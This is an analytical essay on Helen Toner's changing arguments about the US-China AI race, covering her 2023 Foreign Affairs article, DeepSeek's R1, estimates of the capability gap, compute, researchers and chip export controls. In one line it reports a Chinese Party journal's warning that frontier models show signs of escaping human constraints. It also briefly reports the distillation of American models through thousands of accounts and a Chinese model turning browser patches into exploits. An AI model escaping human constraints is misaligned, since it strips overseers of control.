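Toner's argument matters more for some government policies than for others. More research funding and more visas would be worthwhile even if China were weak, and both Toner and the 2021 report asked for them. But if the threat is smaller than feared, restrictions that drive researchers abroad do real damage, as does rushing unreliable weapons into service.

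### The Foreign Affairs article

By 2023 people were using the same fear to argue against regulating AI. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry enough for China or someone else to move faster. That month Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI, said the United States was in "a relatively precarious position". Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, which Foreign Affairs published on June 2. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, so she was disputing an argument made by her own company's chief executive. CSET's summary of the article mentions only Toner, though the article drew on a survey of Chinese models by Ding and Jenny Xiao, then a doctoral researcher at Columbia University.

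The article is about large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its main estimate is that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The three based this on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, whom they did not name.

They supported the estimate with examples of Chinese models that had disappointed. In 2021, Forbes had written enthusiastically about WuDao 2.0, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information, and adding them helps little without more data and compute. WuDao also combined the predictions of several models, which inflated its parameter count. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT, it showed only prerecorded examples, and users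 later found that the chatbot struggled with basic mathematics and translation. A Google researcher also found large plagiarised sections in a long survey of the field that the Beijing Academy had published.

These examples show that the systems were not as good as their publicity suggested, but they don't establish a gap of two or three years. The article itself reports that Chinese laboratories had built systems similar to PaLM, which Google had announced only 14 months earlier. "Similar" may refer more to size and design than to performance, but in that case the article would have to compare performance to support its estimate, and it doesn't.

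The evidence on chips is stronger. The survey found 17 Chinese models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese-made chips. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, apparently used much less compute than best practice recommended. Despite this dependence, Chinese groups could still legally rent advanced American chips through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

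Censorship was another handicap. Developers can control a language model's output only crudely, so a company that has to avoid many political topics also makes its chatbot less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules from April 2023 would also have made developers verify the truth of their training material, which is close to impossible with text collected from the web. The Chinese government softened that requirement in the final rules in July, which weakened this part of the case.

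Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead to China. They wanted Congress to give legal force to principles the government had already drafted, including NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Their conclusion depended on comparing the American lead with the delay that regulation would cause, but they estimated only the lead. If new rules delayed American companies by six months, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, but a six-month lead would disappear. Opponents of regulation could also cite their account of China, which shows that heavy rules can hold an industry back. They answered that carefully designed rules need not do so, but did not settle who would enforce the American rules or who would be liable when things went wrong.

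They also wrote that Americans had a history of overestimating their competitors' technology, citing the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", both of which turned out to be fictional. Four years earlier, Toner had given Wiblin the opposite lesson about China. Both histories are real, but the one about China is more relevant to judging its capabilities.

A more basic difference from her 2019 argument is that the article accepts the question of who is ahead and answers that the United States has a comfortable lead. This made the case for regulation easier to put to people who believed in a race, but it also made the case depend on China staying behind, whereas her comparison with electricity did not depend on that.

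### Who used it

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, recommended the article the day after it appeared. Harding (2023) thought it showed that the supposed threat from China was no excuse for avoiding regulation. *Regulate or Compete*, an essay on the same question, reached a similar conclusion but conceded, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had not, that guardrails might stifle innovation. It argued that the American lead and the risks of AI were large enough to justify guardrails anyway.

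Opponents of regulation kept citing a race with China to argue their case. Four days after the Foreign Affairs article, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* discusses the essay alongside a full-page newspaper advertisement that Wang bought in January 2025 to tell President Trump that America "must win the AI war". Six months later the White House released an AI plan that made dominance in a global race its primary goal and called for cutting red tape. According to Lawfare, the idea of a race with China is central to the administration's case for deregulation. Estimates of the gap between the two countries do little to rebut that case, because someone who expects the winner to dominate will want to hurry whether the lead is two years or two months.

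## How the argument stands after DeepSeek (2025 to 2026)

The Foreign Affairs estimate, that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, held up for about 19 months. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that had grown out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only the previous September, with a preview of o1. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. The company also published R1's weights and its training method, which largely rewarded the model for correct answers to problems whose answers could be checked.

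The price made an even bigger impression, as DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, at about $5.6 million. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Liu and Widder (2026) write in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told his colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", the label that AlphaGo had received in 2017. Toner told 80,000 Hours that some people went back to her article and called its estimate a joke, saying that China was now close behind the United States.

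### How much R1 proved

R1 did show that a Chinese laboratory could reproduce a new American technique within months. The $5.6 million price was weaker evidence because it left out earlier research and experiments and was calculated as if DeepSeek had rented its chips. DeepSeek also used American chips, Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls.

Toner relayed another reply, from the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. He argued that o1 would be the easiest reasoning model to copy, because such models were new and the first ones had used little compute. He expected later versions to need more, which would make them harder for DeepSeek to match.

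Other critics said that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, took the accusation seriously. She cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. But distillation supplies training data, which is only one part of building a model, and she thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies followed so quickly. She called their engineers "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy on the assumption that they had merely stolen their progress. She acknowledged that public evidence could not settle how much distillation had helped. Anthropic's figures date from a year after R1, so they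 don't show how DeepSeek built it.

### Toner's new number

A few weeks after the release, Toner appeared on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025). She said it was basically right that the United States was leading and that China was "right behind us", but she disputed the picture of two cars on a racetrack, in which any hesitation lets the second car shoot past. She preferred to imagine people hiking through a snowy forest, where the leader has to find the path and tramp down the snow, and those behind have an easier walk. In this comparison, a follower can stay close without being about to take the lead. It is less reassuring about what happens if the follower draws level, since by then the follower would have learned a good deal about developing AI.

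By September 2025, when Toner recorded her interview with 80,000 Hours, she had dropped her 2023 estimate as "clearly not right anymore" and put the gap at six to 12 months. OpenAI had previewed o3, the successor to o1, the previous December, and as far as she knew, no Chinese company had shown anything as good in the nine months since. She said the smallest gap on record was the three months between o1 and R1. R1 actually came a little over four months after the preview of o1 and about six weeks after the full version, so the size of that gap depends on which release one counts from.

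She also described the source of the old estimate slightly differently, mentioning "some Chinese investors and folks over there" where the article had cited conversations with Chinese AI researchers. She still stood by the article's conclusion about regulation, although the shorter lead weakens it.

### Is there a finish line?

Toner was happy to say that the two countries were competing, but she still objected to the idea of a race. She told 80,000 Hours that a race has a finish line, and whoever comes second gets nothing. She could imagine such a finish line if AI became able to improve itself, with each generation building a better one, because a small lead might then grow until nobody could close it. She did not think it at all clear that this would happen.

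That exception has become more important. In April 2026 she told the Senate that the leading companies increasingly relied on their own models to automate their work, and that many researchers and chief executives thought this could lead to runaway progress. She did not say that this had begun, but she wanted companies to disclose how far the automation had gone. Her 2019 comparison with electricity does not cover a technology that helps to improve itself.

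Toner's second argument against racing applies even if the race has a finish line. Asked whether the United States was on track to stop China from stealing its best models, she said no. Building the best model first is worth less if China can steal it, though a country with little compute would still struggle to make full use of a stolen model.

Toner said that Beijing's big push was its "AI Plus" plan, which integrates AI into sectors such as manufacturing and health care. But her CSET colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang had found that Beijing was also pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. The evidence is hard to interpret because Chinese uses the same term for AGI and the more mundane "general-purpose AI". Toner saw little sign that China's leaders were going all out for AGI, as the leading American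 companies were, though she thought DeepSeek was. She did not think the American government was either.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave similar reasons in May 2026 for doubting that the two countries were in one race. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), a New York Times interview with Ross Douthat, Chan said China was running "multiple races" to make models cheaper, spread them widely and put AI into robots that could make up for a shrinking workforce. His best evidence was that Beijing had declined Nvidia's H200, a better chip than China could previously buy, after the Trump administration agreed to allow its sale. A government racing to build AGI, he argued, would have bought as many as it could.

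The refusal has other possible explanations. Toner had suggested that an earlier refusal of Nvidia chips might be a bargaining position. Some officials may want to force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, while some buyers may be holding out for better chips or getting them by other routes. Chan's inference is reasonable, but a government that wanted AGI in ten years, on its own chips, might behave the same way.

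### Three months or ten?

Recent estimates of the capability gap differ by a factor of three, largely because they measure different things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of general capability, and in October 2026 it published a separate comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks, separating tests with public questions from tests with private ones. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, gave a House committee an Epoch AI average for Chinese models as a group.

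| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, with public closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average |
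| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | Open and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests is probably the most revealing. Developers can practise on public questions, and the answers can leak into training data, so public scores tend to overstate the abilities of models from a company that is trying to look as if it has caught up. A model can also do well on general tests while lagging in cybersecurity, which is a narrower skill. But a model that lags by six months can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

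How close China appears to be also depends on the date of the comparison. On October 23, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users, with the weights to follow. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored 55 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only one model scored higher, at 58, and three leading American models scored 53. These scores suggested that China had almost caught up, but six weeks later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

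Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. In 2023 the open model closest to the frontier was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. By December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Lohn (2026), a colleague of Toner's at CSET, told the Commission that American companies had lost the lead in open models and that even major American firms used Chinese ones, which they could run on their own servers. He thought it was a mistake to assume that China shared the American fixation on the leading edge. Toner had said on a 2025 podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, that giving models away makes good sense for whoever is behind, because it shows off their work and attracts talent, so it is not a sign of goodwill.

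None of the figures covers models that American companies have built but not released. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The American lead may therefore be larger than the gap between released models. When American companies withhold models, that public gap can also shrink without any Chinese progress. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Kimi's successors will look closer to the frontier for as long as the pause lasts.

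By any of these measures, Toner was right in 2019 that China had not caught up, and her 2023 estimate is now badly out of date. Her later estimate of a six to 12 month gap fits the results in private tests and in cybersecurity, but it is longer than the gap on the general indexes of 2026.

### Where the chips are

America's lead over China is far larger in compute than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

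David Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow who had directed technology policy at the National Security Council, compared American and Huawei chip production for senators in June. His *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent as many.

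However, Chinese companies can also get chips made outside China. Feith also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, around a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres, and for months their foreign subsidiaries could apparently buy the newest ones through a gap in the rules.

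These figures are hard to reconcile with Feith's view that compute is likely to be the decisive factor, because companies with so little of it stay within a few months of the frontier. Smuggled chips and rented compute explain part of this, and distillation perhaps another part. CNAS (2026) warned that each American model that Chinese developers distil lets them lock in gains. Efficient engineering must explain some of the rest. Compute may also matter more for using models than for matching their test scores, because a country with more chips can run many more copies of an equally good model.

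Toner did not discuss compute at length before the Commission in 2019, although CSET began its research on chips that year. Compute now looks like the strongest American advantage, well ahead of the two she emphasised, talent and basic research.

### Researchers and data

DeepSeek exposed the weak point in Toner's argument about where AI researchers move, because China had not needed to become a hub for foreign talent. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, a Hoover Institution study by Zegart and Johnston (2025), traced the careers of the more than 200 researchers behind the company's five main papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left it for school or work. Almost a quarter had spent time at American institutions, but most of those had returned to China.

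The other half of her argument has held up well. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American universities and companies in 2019, and found 87 of them still at American institutions. The study can't show whether today's students will also stay. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration's deterrents to skilled immigrants and its cuts to science funding were among the most damaging things it had done to American competitiveness.

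Her argument about data has held up best. In her 2026 testimony, she listed the data used to train a frontier model as trillions of words from the internet and elsewhere, examples people write for training, ratings of competing answers, and text from other models. She did not list shopping records. Chinese companies put 16 million queries to an American chatbot, which they would have had less reason to do if China's consumer data had been the decisive resource that Kai-Fu Lee described.

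Surveillance is the clearest exception to American leadership. Toner told Clearer Thinking that China was "unambiguously" ahead there because its government wanted the technology and the public could not object, while Western publics argued over whether to let governments use it. Having plenty of camera footage must also help, which is consistent with her original point that data are useful for the task they come from.

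She was much less certain about armies and the wider economy, where advantage depends on how well organisations use AI. She said a company's two-year lead helps little if the other side's military is better at buying and installing the AI available to it. Ding's research suggested that the United States should be better at this because of its business software and cloud services, but she could not name a field where the difference was already clear.

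### Warnings from Beijing

Professors told Toner in 2018 that they had not thought about the risks of AI, but plenty has now been written about those risks. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie, called its language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

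An essay in a Party journal is better evidence of what officials may safely say than of what they will do, and Toner's experience is a reason for caution. In the summer of 2025 she returned to China for the first time in years, for a conference in Shanghai. She later told ChinaTalk about a discussion elsewhere at which the Chinese organisers could not agree whether to talk about superintelligence or about development more broadly. She also recalled that the Americans sent technical experts to the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese sent specialists in dealing with Americans. Relations had warmed by November 2026, when Liu and Widder expected Trump and Xi to continue a dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

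### What the controls are for

Talk of an AI race with China is as common in Washington as it was in 2019. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) was testimony to a House committee in January, and in April Dmitri Alperovitch told another that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher" (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). Toner told Cognitive Revolution that AI companies had taken up the theme because beating China was the one thing people in Washington could agree on, which made it the easiest way to ask for contracts and freedom from regulation.

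The evidence for the hawkish case has changed since 2019, when its supporters usually stressed China's strength. Feith instead stressed China's weakness in chips, which he called its main chokepoint, and urged Congress to protect the American advantage with tighter limits on chips, chipmaking machines and remote access. To those who say that controls only push China to build its own industry, he replied that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Those examples show that Beijing will build an industry without being provoked, but not that controls have no effect on how fast it does so.

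Chan thought export controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but sped up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. He would still keep the current controls, because a few months' lead gives American companies time to test their own systems against a model that is good at hacking before a Chinese model has the same ability. His objection was to the race's effect in the United States, where he thought it encouraged recklessness about safety. Douthat gave him the hawks' answer that if superintelligence is two to six years away, a lead of three to six months may be extremely important. Chan replied that nobody could know the timeline, and that even with the best chips Beijing would probably do more of what it was already doing. That reply will not do much to reassure someone who takes the short timeline seriously.

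Toner is closer to Feith on chips than her 2019 warnings about restrictions might suggest. She told 80,000 Hours that she judges a restriction by what the other side will do instead. There is no point in refusing to sell a country light bulbs that it can buy elsewhere, but only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. She thought the case for controlling such machines was solid and the case for controlling the chips themselves was more complicated. By April 2026 she sounded firmer, calling control of chips and computing power "really the best lever we have", according to *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2026), published by Senator Durbin's office. This is compatible with the narrow controls she accepted in 2019, though it gives controls a much larger place in her advice.

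Toner complained that officials kept changing the purpose of the chip controls. At first they said the controls were meant to hinder China's military and its human rights abuses, but drones and face recognition don't need huge clusters of data-centre chips. Then the aim was to stop China from building the most advanced AI, which she thought made sense. Later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as market share, so selling chips to China counted as winning. A policy can't achieve both of the last two aims. She also said that how much the controls help Huawei is an empirical question, and that she had not seen a good answer to it.
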